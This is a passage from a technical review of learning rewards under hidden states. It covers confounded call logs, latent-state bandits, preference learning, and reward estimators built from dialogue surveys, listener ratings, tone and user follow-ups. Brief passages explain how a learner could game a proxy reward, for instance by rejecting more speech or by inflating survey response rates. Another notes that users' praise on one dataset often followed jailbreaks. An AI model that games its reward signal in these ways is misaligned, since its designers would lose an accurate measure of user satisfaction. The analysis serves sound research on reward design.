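for every value of z, where Y is the outcome and a the action. The average outcome if everyone received action a is then Σ_w h(w, a) P(w). For continuing, h is about 1.13 when the detector is silent and −0.03 when it fires. These are not probabilities, but averaging them over the detector's reports gives exactly 0.9 for calm callers and 0.2 for frustrated ones.

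The method has three main conditions. First, among callers in the same mood who received the same action, the key presses must carry no further information about the detector's report or the outcome. A menu that fails for one type of request would violate this, since those callers would press keys repeatedly and also end up dissatisfied. Second, among callers in the same mood, the detector's report must be unrelated to the agent's choice, so the detector has to use speech from before the decision, and the agents must not have seen its output. Third, the detector's firing rate must differ between the two groups, or the slope is zero divided by zero. If the difference is small, the estimate is imprecise. In this log the gap is 14.4 points with a standard error of about 5, so 1,000 real calls would give only a rough estimate of the correct answer, 55%.

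*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies the idea to sequences of decisions. It uses the previous and current observations as the two proxies, so no measurements beyond those in the log are needed. Its third condition is that the matrices linking the two observations and the hidden state are invertible, which is the many-state version of requiring different firing rates. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos note that this condition fails if the hidden factor is drawn afresh at every step, because the previous observation then carries no information about the current value. The method therefore suits a lasting trait, such as a patient's frailty, better than brief irritation.

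The test is a simulated intensive care unit. Over nine hours, a doctor chooses among three treatment intensities for a patient in one of four recorded conditions, from stable to critical. The doctor also knows whether the patient is at high or low risk, but the log omits this. A model fitted directly to the log predicted the next hour well, but its errors built up quickly over longer forecasts. The corrected model was more accurate from the second step onwards, and the policy learned with it obtained about 1.4% more reward.

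That is a small gain, and the theorem does not strictly cover the test. The proof inverts a matrix that relates observations to full states, which requires equal numbers of each, but the simulated unit has four observations and eight full states (four conditions times two levels of risk). The correction also applies only to the reward. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos still estimate the transitions by averaging over the patients who received each treatment, so those estimates still depend on how the doctor chose treatments.

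Estimating a bridge function takes two stages, and earlier methods used a separate part of the data for each. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, rotates the parts so that every record contributes to both stages. This makes better use of a short log, but the proxies must still meet the same conditions.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that designers whose log has no adequate proxies assume a limit on the confounding and compute a range of values for each action. Suppose they assume that, under either action, satisfaction would differ by at most 20 points between the callers who received that action and those who received the other. Continuing with everyone would then satisfy between 73% and 91.5% of callers, and transferring everyone would satisfy between 44% and 64%. The ranges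 do not overlap, so continuing appears to be safely better. That conclusion is wrong because the true differences, 56 points for continuing and 32 for transferring, exceed the assumed limit. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows the designers how much confounding would overturn their conclusion. In this example, the ranges begin to overlap once they allow a difference of 29 points.

### Hidden states that change while the system learns

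A system that gathers its own data avoids the agents' bias, because it has no access to callers' tone and so cannot use it to favour the frustrated ones. It can still go wrong by averaging outcomes across hidden states. Much of the research on this uses bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the outcome of that action. In the bandits below, the learner sees its reward and only the state is hidden.

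Suppose a phone company's network is down half the time, and its phone line picks one of three opening scripts without any data on outages. A sales offer satisfies 90% of callers in normal hours and 10% during an outage. An apology does the reverse. A neutral greeting satisfies 60% at any time. The averages are 50%, 50% and 60%, so a learner that averages its rewards settles on the greeting, although its satisfaction rate is 30 percentage points below that of the best script both in normal hours and during outages.

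In *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits*, Jin, Hung and colleagues (2026) use the last action and its reward as a clue to the current state. If the sales offer has just failed badly, there is probably an outage. Their algorithm, LC-UCB, passes the last action and reward to LinUCB, a standard method that predicts each action's reward as a linear function of the context (the information available before the choice) and adds a bonus when the prediction is uncertain. LC-UCB never estimates how the hidden state changes.

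The pair is informative when the state tends to persist and the last action pays differently in different states. Jin and colleagues show that the best guess at the state from this pair is wrong with probability at most

β + (S − 1) exp(−γ² / 8σ²),

averaged over the last actions. Here S is the number of states, β is the largest chance that the next state is not the likeliest one, γ is the smallest difference between two states in the mean reward of the last action, and σ is the size of the noise. With two states and γ = 0.4, the second term is 0.0003 when σ is 0.05 and 0.92 when σ is 0.5. For the neutral greeting γ is zero, so a line that uses it learns nothing about the outage.

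Sometimes one action is not enough to identify the state. In an example from the paper, the first action gives a reward of 0.4 in two different states, while the second gives 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other. The learner has to try both actions to find out which is better. If it serves two callers at once, it can try one action on each. Otherwise it must try them in turn, which works only if the state does not change in between. The adaptive versions of the algorithm probe in this way after a surprising reward, when two actions look almost equally good, or when the last probe was long ago. Under a fixed schedule, the best interval between probes is proportional to 1/√q, where q is the chance that the state changes in one round, so if outages start and end four times as often, the line should probe twice as often.

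The experiments used two actions and randomly generated rewards. The table gives the regret over 20,000 rounds for four methods that serve one caller at a time. UCB1 averages all past rewards, sliding-window UCB averages recent ones, and AdaSP-UCB is LC-UCB with adaptive probing. Unless a row lists a different value, there were ten states, the state changed in 1% of rounds, and σ was 0.01.

| Setting | UCB1 | Sliding-window UCB | LC-UCB | AdaSP-UCB |
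|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states | 1,102 | 1,394 | 118 | 586 |
| 10 states | 2,763 | 1,477 | 1,530 | 708 |
| 50 states | 3,504 | 1,501 | 2,067 | 709 |
| State changes in half of rounds | 4,378 | 4,953 | 3,625 | 4,517 |
| σ = 0.5 | 3,120 | 2,041 | 2,481 | 4,118 |

LC-UCB performs very well with two states. Jin and colleagues write that it consistently beat the older methods, but in their own results the sliding window did slightly better with ten states and clearly better with 50. Probing is worthwhile as long as the state is stable and the rewards have little noise. The last row matters most for a phone line, because a single yes-or-no answer about satisfaction has a standard deviation of up to 0.5. At that level of noise, probing loses more reward than it helps recover.

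Before acting, the learner often also sees a context that depends on the hidden state, such as the number of calls waiting. Li and Stoltz (2026), in *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics*, fit a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states, each of which produces an observation) to these contexts. They use the model to compute a belief about the current state, then learn what each action is worth in each state. The number of states must be known, and their labels must stay consistent from one round to the next.

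Earlier work by Nelson and colleagues assumed that the reward depends on the belief about the state, which makes the problem an ordinary contextual bandit. In Li and Stoltz's model, the reward depends on the state itself, as it does for a real caller. Past rewards therefore contain information about the state, and because the learner uses them to make choices, its choices are related to the state in a way that a belief computed from contexts alone doesn't capture. Li and Stoltz address this by dividing learning into stages and keeping the reward estimates fixed within each one. The only rewards that affect the learner's choices are then from earlier stages, and these are mostly unrelated to the current state if the influence of past states fades quickly.

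Over N rounds the regret is at most of order N^(7/8), against N^(3/4) in the simpler model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per round after 100 million rounds would be 0.1, against 0.01 in the simpler model. These rates are slow, although Li and Stoltz do not show that they are the best possible. The regret is also measured against a policy that knows the model but sees only the contexts, which is a weaker benchmark than the one used for LC-UCB.

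A test of the new method used partly simulated data about bank clients. The bank could call, email or leave each client alone while the economy moved between inflation and recession. In 100 runs, the new method's losses per round shrank, while those of plain LinUCB stayed constant.

### From a wrong model to a wrong reward

Suppose the line's model puts the detector's firing rate on calm callers at 10%, when the true rate is 30%. If the predicted belief that a caller is frustrated is 0.42, a firing should raise it to 0.66, but the line raises it to 0.85. If the line then learns its reward function from examples described in terms of its beliefs, the error carries over into the reward function.

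*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) traces the error along this path. Nobody observes a reward. Instead, a person picks the better of two recorded calls. The system describes each call by features summed over its turns, such as the expected number of turns on which the caller was frustrated. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first call is 1 / (1 + e^(−μ·φ)). Here φ is the difference between the two calls' features, and μ, which the system learns, gives the weight of each feature in the reward.

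Because the model is wrong on every turn, every update adds a new error to the belief. Whether the errors pile up depends on how quickly old ones fade. Zolnouri and Cayci measure this with two overlaps:

κ_P = min Σₓ min{T(s, a, x), T(s′, a, x)},

κ_O = min Σₒ min{O(s, o), O(s′, o)},

where the outer minimum runs over all pairs of states s and s′, over all actions in the first case, and over all the models under consideration. A κ_P of 1 means that the next state does not depend on the current one, and a κ_O of 1 means that the observations carry no information. The condition is

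α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O) < 1.

If it holds, the expected error in the belief after t turns is at most c(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), where c is the error that a single turn can add. The expected error therefore never exceeds c/(1 − α). In the paper's four-state example, κ_P is 0.71 and κ_O is 0.32, so α is 0.88 and the limit is about eight times c.

The phone line does not meet the condition. With the numbers first used for it, continuing leaves a calm caller calm with probability 0.9 and makes a frustrated one calm with probability 0.2, so κ_P is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The detector actually fires on 80% of frustrated callers and 30% of calm ones, so κ_O is at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and α is at least 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. A better detector would make α larger, since a sharp observation can magnify a mistake in the belief. The condition would hold for any detector if κ_P were at least 0.75, but then a caller's mood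 would hardly carry over from one turn to the next. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the errors may stay bounded even when it fails. But the guarantee does not cover people whose moods last, for whom the previous observation is a good proxy.

The error in the estimated reward weights splits into two parts. Up to logarithms, it is at most of order

√d / (ρ√n) + C√ε,

where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons, ε the average error in the beliefs, C a constant, and ρ a quantity that shrinks quickly as calls get longer. The first part comes from having too few comparisons, and quadrupling their number halves it. The second comes from the wrong model and does not depend on n. Once n is around 1/ε, further comparisons bring little, and the designers would do better to improve the model, for instance by having people label the callers' moods in a sample of recordings.

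Zolnouri and Cayci tested the links separately on synthetic problems but did not test the whole chain from raw data to a reward. When they ran a slightly wrong model beside the true one, the gap between the resulting beliefs rose at first and then levelled off. In a second experiment, they added belief errors of a set size and fitted reward weights to between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. The estimates improved with more comparisons and were generally worse with larger belief errors.

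Their method for learning the model also treats the sequence of actions as fixed in advance. The agents in the log chose their actions based on what they heard from the caller, so fitting the model to those calls would bring back the confounding.

### Ratings that depend on the rater's own state

The Bradley–Terry fit assumes that a person's judgement depends only on the calls and chance, but it also depends on the person's mood. A caller who has had to repeat a request three times may give one star to an answer that they would have given five stars at the start of the call.

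*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's ratings or comparisons of its output. In its example, a person reading text from a language model may become happy, frustrated or amused. The system has access to the full text but not to the reader's internal state. That state depends on everything so far, and the reader's satisfaction depends on the state and the latest words. The system receives only a noisy signal of that satisfaction, such as a thumbs up.

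The system cannot learn how the internal state develops, because nobody ever observes it. Kausik and colleagues prove that the expected reward of any policy stays the same if the hidden state is replaced by its probability distribution given the visible history, so the system doesn't need to learn how the state develops. For the phone line, it is enough to learn how ratings depend on what has happened in the call, without labelling the cause "frustration".

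Treating each possible history as a separate state creates far too many states. With two recorded situations, three actions and ten turns, there are 6¹⁰ histories, or about 60 million. The algorithms of Kausik and colleagues learn the visible part of the process separately and fit the ratings with a restricted family of functions. The regret from the visible process then grows as a power of the call's length instead of exponentially. The gain depends on finding a simple family that fits, such as one in which ratings fall with the number of reprompts.

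Feedback during the interaction can help even more. The paper compares the task to opening a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit. With reliable clicks, a lock with ten digits and ten options for each would take at most 100 tries, compared with up to ten billion without clicks. A rating after every turn can similarly reduce the number of tries needed for a long call when each turn builds on the last.

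Comparisons raise a further problem in live use because users receive both options. A company could compare each new policy with a fixed old one and treat the share of wins as a score. That would be good enough for learning, but half of what users received would still come from the old policy, so regret counted over both options would grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Kausik and colleagues prove that a naive conversion from scores to comparisons fails by this measure and construct one that works.

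People in the same state may also use a scale differently. Suppose callers of one type typically rate continuing 9 and a transfer 7, and those of another type rate them 4 and 6. A new caller rates them 5 and 3. These ratings are closer to the second type's, so a system that matches numbers will transfer the caller, who prefers to continue but gives low marks. *Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) avoids this by assuming that each hidden state fixes only the order in which a person ranks the actions. For each state, its algorithm finds the average ratings that best fit the person's answers while keeping to that state's order. It then picks a state at random, favouring those with a good fit, and takes that state's best action.

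In the paper's experiments, when everyone used the same rating scale, this method did about as well as one that knew the exact average ratings for each state, and it did better when people's scales differed. But it needs a list of the possible orders in advance and several ratings from the same person, which a phone line may never get from someone who calls once.

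## Turning voice, behaviour and ratings into a reward signal

A phone line that rarely gets ratings can still learn from them if it can predict the missing ones. Its designers choose signals they can log on every call, such as the number of reprompts or the speech recogniser's confidence. They collect labels for a sample of calls, for example "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", and fit an estimator, a function that predicts the label from the signals. The estimator then scores every call, and the learning algorithm uses the score as its reward.

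The meaning of that reward depends on whether the labels came from the caller, an outside annotator who listened to a recording, or a task that the experimenters set in advance. An estimator's accuracy measures only its agreement with that source. Suppose an estimator matches annotators' labels on 90% of calls, and those labels match what callers would have said on 80%. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the estimator matches the callers on only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of calls.

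### Predicting a survey answer

Early evaluations of dialogue systems produced several measures and no way to weigh them against each other. One train timetable system completed more requests than its rival, for instance, but its dialogues were about twice as long. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed to get the weights from users. They model the performance of a system as

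Performance = α N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ N(cᵢ),

where κ measures task success, each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns spent repairing misunderstandings, and N rescales a measure to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Task success is

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

P(A) is the share of items, such as departure cities and times, that the system and the user conveyed correctly, and P(E) is the share that would be right by chance. A system that gets 79.5% of items right when chance would give 7.9% scores 0.78. Users fill in a satisfaction survey, and linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict their answers. In the paper's worked example, which uses 16 hypothetical users, task success and repairs account for 92% of the variation in satisfaction.

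Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used the method to train a real system. ELVIS read people their email over the phone. In the training phase, 73 people made three calls each while ELVIS chose at random between strategies, such as leading the caller step by step or letting the caller speak freely. After each call, the caller filled in a survey that gave a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. The regression produced

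Performance = 0.27 Comp + 0.54 MRS − 0.09 BargeIn% + 0.15 Rejection%.

Comp records whether the caller believed they had completed the task, and MRS is a score for how well ELVIS understood the caller. The last two terms are the rates at which callers interrupted ELVIS and ELVIS rejected what it heard. The formula explained 39% of the variation in callers' satisfaction scores, and 38% on calls not used to fit it.

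Each training call then received its predicted performance as a reward at the end, and an algorithm related to Q-learning found the best strategy for each situation. The learned policy led callers step by step. Six new people made 18 calls to it and gave an average satisfaction score of 31.7, against 27.5 in the training phase (p = 0.047). The test was small, and the system it was compared with acted at random. Training calls in which ELVIS led the caller had already averaged 28.9. However, the final scores came from a caller survey rather than the formula that had trained the policy, which is not true of most later studies. Call length alone is a poor proxy for satisfaction. Training calls in which callers could speak freely were 43 seconds shorter on average, but their satisfaction scores were 3.9 points lower.

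The positive rejection-rate term may only offset a penalty in MRS, which already takes rejections into account. The term is harmless in a regression that only describes calls, but a learner that controlled how often ELVIS rejected speech could try to raise its reward by rejecting more of it. ELVIS could not do this because its designers had fixed how it handled rejections.

Walker's formula also still needed people to supply Comp, which came from the survey, and MRS, which someone had to calculate by comparing recordings with the recogniser's output. A line that serves the public would have neither figure for most of its calls.

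### Scores from outside listeners

A single score for a whole call also gives little information about which turn annoyed the caller. For interaction quality, a measure dating from 2011, three listeners score a recorded call after every exchange, from 5 (satisfied) down to 1 (extremely unsatisfied), and the median score is the label. Having callers score each exchange themselves would lengthen the call and probably irritate them, because they would have to press a key or speak a number after every turn.

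Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared the two sources directly. In a laboratory study, 38 people made 128 calls to the Pittsburgh bus information system and rated each exchange as they went. Listeners, who were advanced students of computer science and engineering, later rated the same 2,897 exchanges. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66 and a kappa of 0.5. (Kappa is again agreement corrected for chance, here with smaller penalties for near misses.)

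The researchers also trained estimators on each kind of rating. The table gives results for the method that did best overall. Average recall is the share of exchanges the estimator scores exactly right, calculated separately for each of the five scores and then averaged, so random guessing would give 0.20.

| Estimator trained on | Tested against | Average recall | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
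| Callers' ratings | Callers' ratings | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Listeners' ratings | Listeners' ratings | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Listeners' ratings | Callers' ratings | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

An estimator built from listeners' ratings thus looks accurate until someone tests it against callers' own ratings. One likely reason is that listeners and estimators both work from the record of the call, while callers also know what they wanted, how rushed they are and how they feel. Ultes and colleagues nonetheless recommend listeners' ratings in general, because they are cheaper and "similar enough" to users' own. That is reasonable for finding the worst calls in a log, but less convincing for frustration that callers keep to themselves, because listeners cannot detect it from the recording.

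### Neural estimators

Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, took their labels from a third source, a simulator. They generated 18,000 restaurant enquiries with a simulated user whose goal they knew, and labelled each dialogue a success if the system had supplied everything the user asked for. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a dialogue turn by turn and carries a summary forward, to predict the label without access to the goal. Its inputs were the user's most recent move, the system's belief, the system's action and the turn number. It predicted the label correctly for more than 93% of new simulated dialogues. No caller or annotator had judged any of these dialogues, so the figure measures agreement with the simulator's definition of success.

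The network then supplied the reward for policies that learned from paid users. The reward was 20 points for a predicted success, minus 1 point per turn. A baseline based its reward on the tasks that the experimenters had set. Paid users often fail to follow their instructions, so the baseline kept only dialogues in which the user's opinion agreed with the official result. It needed about 850 dialogues to obtain 500 usable ones, whereas the network could use all of them. In a final test of 600 dialogues, users reported success in 89.5% of dialogues with the network-trained policies and 84.9% with the baseline. The gap of 4.6 points is less than twice its standard error of about 2.8, so the safe conclusion is that a learner can do without knowledge of the task with no noticeable loss.

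Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021) warn in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* that a system designed only to complete tasks can leave its users dissatisfied or frustrated. They compare two six-turn conversations that both complete the task. The user's language becomes much more positive during one and hardly changes in the other, but a success label would treat them as equal.

*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) trained a recurrent network to predict the listeners' scores instead. The network's inputs were simple facts about each exchange, such as whether the recogniser had understood the caller and whether the system had repeated its question, and included nothing about the words or the task. On 200 calls from the Pittsburgh line, its average recall was 0.54, compared with 0.69 for a human rater. Recall rose to 0.75 when exchanges from the same call appeared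 in both the training and the test data, because the network could partly memorise the calls. Ultes and colleagues had also divided their data by exchange in at least the test that crossed the two kinds of rating, so some figures in the table above may be too high as well.

For a call of T turns that ends with an estimated quality of q, the reward is

R = 5(q − 1) − T.

An eight-turn call that ends with a score of 4 gets a reward of 15 − 8 = 7. If the network scores the same call 3, the reward drops to 2. A one-point error therefore changes the reward as much as five turns do, and the average call in the experiments that followed lasted between about five and eight turns. Ultes nevertheless argues that a one-point error has little impact on the reward. The network's score is within one point of the right score 94% of the time.

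Those experiments trained policies on simulated users looking for restaurants, hotels or laptops. At the highest level of recognition errors, policies rewarded for estimated quality succeeded in 82% of dialogues and took 7.7 turns, while policies rewarded for known success succeeded in 83% and took 8.2 turns. Estimated quality rose from 2.78 to 2.97, but the same estimator supplied the reward and measured the gain. Ultes acknowledges that only one of the two policies was trained to raise this score.

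A network that reads the words can pick up more, but it depends more on the subject of the calls it was trained on. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, trained one on the text of 400 Pittsburgh calls, and it agreed with the listeners slightly better than Ultes's network (average recall 0.55, kappa 0.74 against 0.65). On a difficult version of the bus task, simulated policies trained with it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 81% for policies rewarded for success alone. A graded score may help there because it separates calls that nearly succeed from those that never come close, while the success reward rewards neither. When Rojas-Barahona used the same estimator, which had learned to recognise good calls about buses, to train a restaurant system, success fell to 44%, against 99% with the success reward.

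### Tone of voice

Fellows and colleagues trace work on recognizing emotion from speech in dialogue systems back to at least 2003. According to their review, a 2018 system by Shi combined acoustic cues with the words and the course of the dialogue, and fed the detected sentiment back into the system's training. Voice is the most obvious signal for the phone line, since a caller's tone can reveal frustration even when they say "fine".

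Accuracy figures for such detectors need particular care because many emotion recordings are acted. An actor follows an instruction to sound angry, and that instruction becomes the label, so accuracy on these recordings measures how often the detector recovers the actor's instructions. Actors also tend to express one strong emotion at a time into a good microphone. Callers on a real line are more often mildly annoyed, or annoyed and amused at once, and many try to hide it. The labels for real calls usually come from listeners, who disagree about mild cases.

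The mix of emotions differs too. A set of recordings might contain as much anger as calm, while on a well-run line only a few turns in a hundred may be angry. As with the earlier tone detector, most detections can then be false alarms even if the detector makes few errors on calm callers. Designers who want a reward for their own line would do better to label some of its calls, and ask some of those callers directly, than to rely on a figure from acted speech.

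### Follow-up messages in deployed assistants

Text assistants cannot hear tone of voice, but their users often react in words. In one example from *IQ Net*, which describes an estimator for Amazon's conversational assistant, a user asks for the song "three little ducks", the assistant cannot find it, and the user tries "five little ducks". The rephrased request marks the first response as a defect. In another, the assistant asks whether "light" meant a particular lamp and the user says "yeah", which indicates that the response was fine.

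*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how common such reactions are. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. WildChat contains everyday requests from people who received free access in return for sharing their logs, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare anonymous models. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations. The LMSYS figure is probably too high, because earlier researchers had selected those conversations for containing feedback. Praise was rare, and most of the feedback was negative, with users rephrasing, correcting the model or asking for something missing.

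Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to label the feedback in them. They tested it against their own labels, on which they agreed well (kappa 0.74 for the choice between positive, negative and no feedback). The model's label matched theirs on this three-way choice for 55% of messages. It found only 36% of the messages that the researchers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Precision was 100% in an easier test, but the last message always contained feedback, so any flag would have been correct. Larger and newer models would probably do better, but they would still need to be tested against users' own verdicts, which these labels do not provide.

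A judge that reliably recognises praise may still reward harmful answers. On LMSYS, the prompts that drew praise were of lower quality than average. Liu and colleagues read them and found that many were jailbreaking attempts, in which users encouraged the model when it broke its own rules. On WildChat, the prompts that drew praise were of the highest quality, so praise there was evidence of a good answer, whereas on LMSYS it quite often followed a harmful one.

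Recent systems differ in how much weight they give weak signals. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) computes a reward between −1 and 1 from keywords in the next message. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" lower it, "thanks" and "continue" raise it, and the system reduces the reward if the new message is on a different topic. A user who carries on without correcting anything counts as mildly satisfied. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a stricter method, first asking a language model whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then asking for a score of 100, 80, 20 or 0. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort all count as unclear.

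The strict rule avoids rewarding an assistant for "thanks anyway". However, contented users often move on without comment, and if the system leaves them out, the remaining verdicts will be mostly complaints. A learner can use these verdicts to work out what to stop doing, but they give a poor estimate of overall user satisfaction.

An estimator can also go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the weight people give to different qualities of an answer changes over time, so the model's developers have to recalibrate their automatic judges against people regularly. Some training tasks required the model to ask for missing information, and it began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. The developers added penalties for these questions, weighting each penalty by how precisely its detector matched human labels, and the model asked them less often. A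 phone system trained on calls where a reprompt was necessary could likewise start to reprompt callers unnecessarily.

### What training on feedback has achieved

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate judge. They let the model read the user's follow-up and check which parts of its earlier response it would now be less likely to write. For each token (a word or part of a word), the learning signal is

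Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)],

where π is the model's probability, x the conversation so far, y the response and o the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. With the complaint in view, the model finds the words after "YES" less likely, and training discourages them. If the probability of a token fell from 0.6 to 0.06, its signal would be log 0.1, or about −2.3.

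Under idealised assumptions about users and the model, the same ratio for a whole response equals the user's latent reward minus a normalising term. This links the method to the unobserved reward discussed in earlier sections, but the link depends on how accurately the model interprets the user's message. If the model mistakes sarcasm for praise, it will reinforce the response that provoked the sarcasm.

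The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model picks the better of two answers. The win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, while the other three models gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points. Scores for following instructions also improved slightly. Qwen3-4B also had the clearest loss, falling from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. These results show improved general ability, but none of the people who wrote the follow-ups judged the new models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which uses a related method, comes closer to testing the benefit to individual users. It reports clear gains when it measures results separately for each user, but its models were also trained on a fixed set of past conversations, not on a live service.

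Liu and colleagues had less success. They found that an earlier approach, which promotes responses that users praised and suppresses those they criticised, can make a model worse. They tried instead to use the content of the criticism by giving it to a stronger model, which rewrote each criticised response. Training on the rewrites helped on short, human-written questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

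One of their comparisons suggests why. The stronger model also answered the original questions from scratch, without the feedback, and an automatic judge compared the two versions on LMSYS conversations. The judge preferred the rewrite 48% of the time when it was shown the feedback and 19% of the time when it was not. Users often ask in a follow-up for something they did not request in the first question, such as a shorter answer or a different format. A model that learns to provide this in advance will also do so for the next user, who may not want it.

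Machine translation shows a similar contrast between casual and deliberate feedback. A translation service can treat a user's correction as negative feedback and copying the translation unchanged as positive feedback. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) report in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that the feedback logged by an online shop's translation system was too noisy to learn from. Ratings collected specifically for training worked better. Riezler (2019) describes in *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* a reward estimator trained on ratings of just 800 translations. A translation system trained with this estimator improved by more than 1 point on BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100.

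Those raters agreed with each other more when they scored single translations from one to five than when they chose the better of two. Agreement was 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for choices, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two translations that differ by a few words are hard to rank, and scores also let the researchers correct for raters who are consistently generous or harsh. The level of agreement between raters limits how well any estimator can match them all.

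### Silence, politeness and people who never rate

A user who says nothing more may have got what they needed or given up. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with 20,000 conversations, of which about 6,000 (30%) consisted of one request and one response. Their method needs a follow-up from the user, so they left these conversations out and the trained models learned nothing from them. Counting them all as successes would have been no safer. On a phone line, the point at which a caller hangs up is a useful signal. A caller who hangs up straight after hearing the bus time is probably content, but one who hangs up during the third reprompt probably is not.

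Positive signals raise a related difficulty. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) distinguishes whether a user liked an answer from whether the user had any occasion to give feedback. Copying depends on both. Suppose users like 70% of an assistant's factual answers and copy half of the ones they like, or 35% of the total. They like 90% of its casual replies but copy only 5% of the ones they like, or 4.5% of the total. An estimator that treats every uncopied answer as a failure would rate the factual answers almost eight times as good, although users liked them less. Designers can correct for this if they know how often people copy answers they like, as with other known error rates.

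Politeness does more damage because it hides the error from the people checking for it. If four in ten frustrated callers stay courteous, listeners will mark many of them as satisfied, and an estimator trained on those labels will learn to treat courtesy as satisfaction. It may still score well in a test because the test labels contain the same mistake. Asking the callers only partly helps, since Young and colleagues found that some people using the Pittsburgh line said all went well just to be polite.

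A change in policy can also change how people who answer surveys differ from those who don't. In the survey example at the start, only 14 of the 44 replies (32%) came from calm callers. Suppose the designers add a friendly closing sentence that changes no one's mood but triples the reply rate among calm callers. Now 42 of 72 replies come from calm callers, and measured satisfaction rises to 58%. A learner rewarded with survey results would adopt the closing sentence because it greatly increases the reward.

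Designers can partly correct for this when the reasons for replying are in the log. If older callers reply more often, each of their replies can count for less. This correction fails when the reason is the caller's mood, which the survey was supposed to measure. Designers then need answers from some of the people who would normally stay silent, so they have to choose carefully whom to ask.

### Accuracy for different groups of callers

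An estimator fitted to one population scores everyone by that population's habits. The network that Ultes trained relies on whether the recogniser understood the caller and whether the system repeated its question. A caller with an unfamiliar accent will probably trigger more of these failures and get a lower predicted score. The lower score is partly accurate, because the system is serving that caller badly. But the network learned how much a repeated question lowers the score from calls to one bus information line in Pittsburgh, and people elsewhere may mind repetition more or less. Keyword lists have the same weakness, since "thanks" expresses gratitude in some settings and ends a complaint in others, and an English list does not work in another language.

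The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that, in experiments, PARADISE also could not distinguish between user groups. Its single set of weights describes an average user, so if novices value step-by-step guidance and experienced callers resent it, a policy trained on the formula will suit whichever group made more of the training calls.

High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a minority of callers. Suppose 80% of callers speak the majority dialect, and an estimator is right for 95% of them but only 70% of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Designers can find the gap only by collecting labels for both groups and reporting accuracy separately for each. The labels should preferably come from the callers, because a listener from outside the group may misread the same tone of voice that misled the estimator.

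## Correcting a proxy whose error rates are known

A detector that makes mistakes can still supply a reward that is right on average if someone has measured how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose the phone line has a tone detector, built from labelled calls as in the previous section, that fires on 80% of frustrated callers and 10% of calm ones. Let the true reward r be 1 if the caller ends the turn calm and 0 if not, and let the proxy p be 1 if the detector doesn't fire and 0 if it does. The proxy is then 1 for 90% of calm callers and 20% of frustrated ones.

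### Removing the bias

The average proxy for a caller whose true reward is r is

E[p | r] = 0.2 + 0.7r.

Solving for r gives the corrected reward

r̂ = (p − 0.2) / 0.7,

which is 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 after a silence and −0.2/0.7 = −0.29 after a firing. Its average is (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2)/0.7 = 1 for calm callers and (0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2)/0.7 = 0 for frustrated ones, as it should be.

The true reward for a single turn can't be 1.14 or negative, but a learning algorithm such as Q-learning averages over many turns, so it can use r̂ in place of r.

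### The cost in extra calls

Suppose the line is testing two opening scripts. Script A leaves 70% of callers calm and script B leaves 60%. The proxy reads 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 69% for A and 62% for B, so A still looks better, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.

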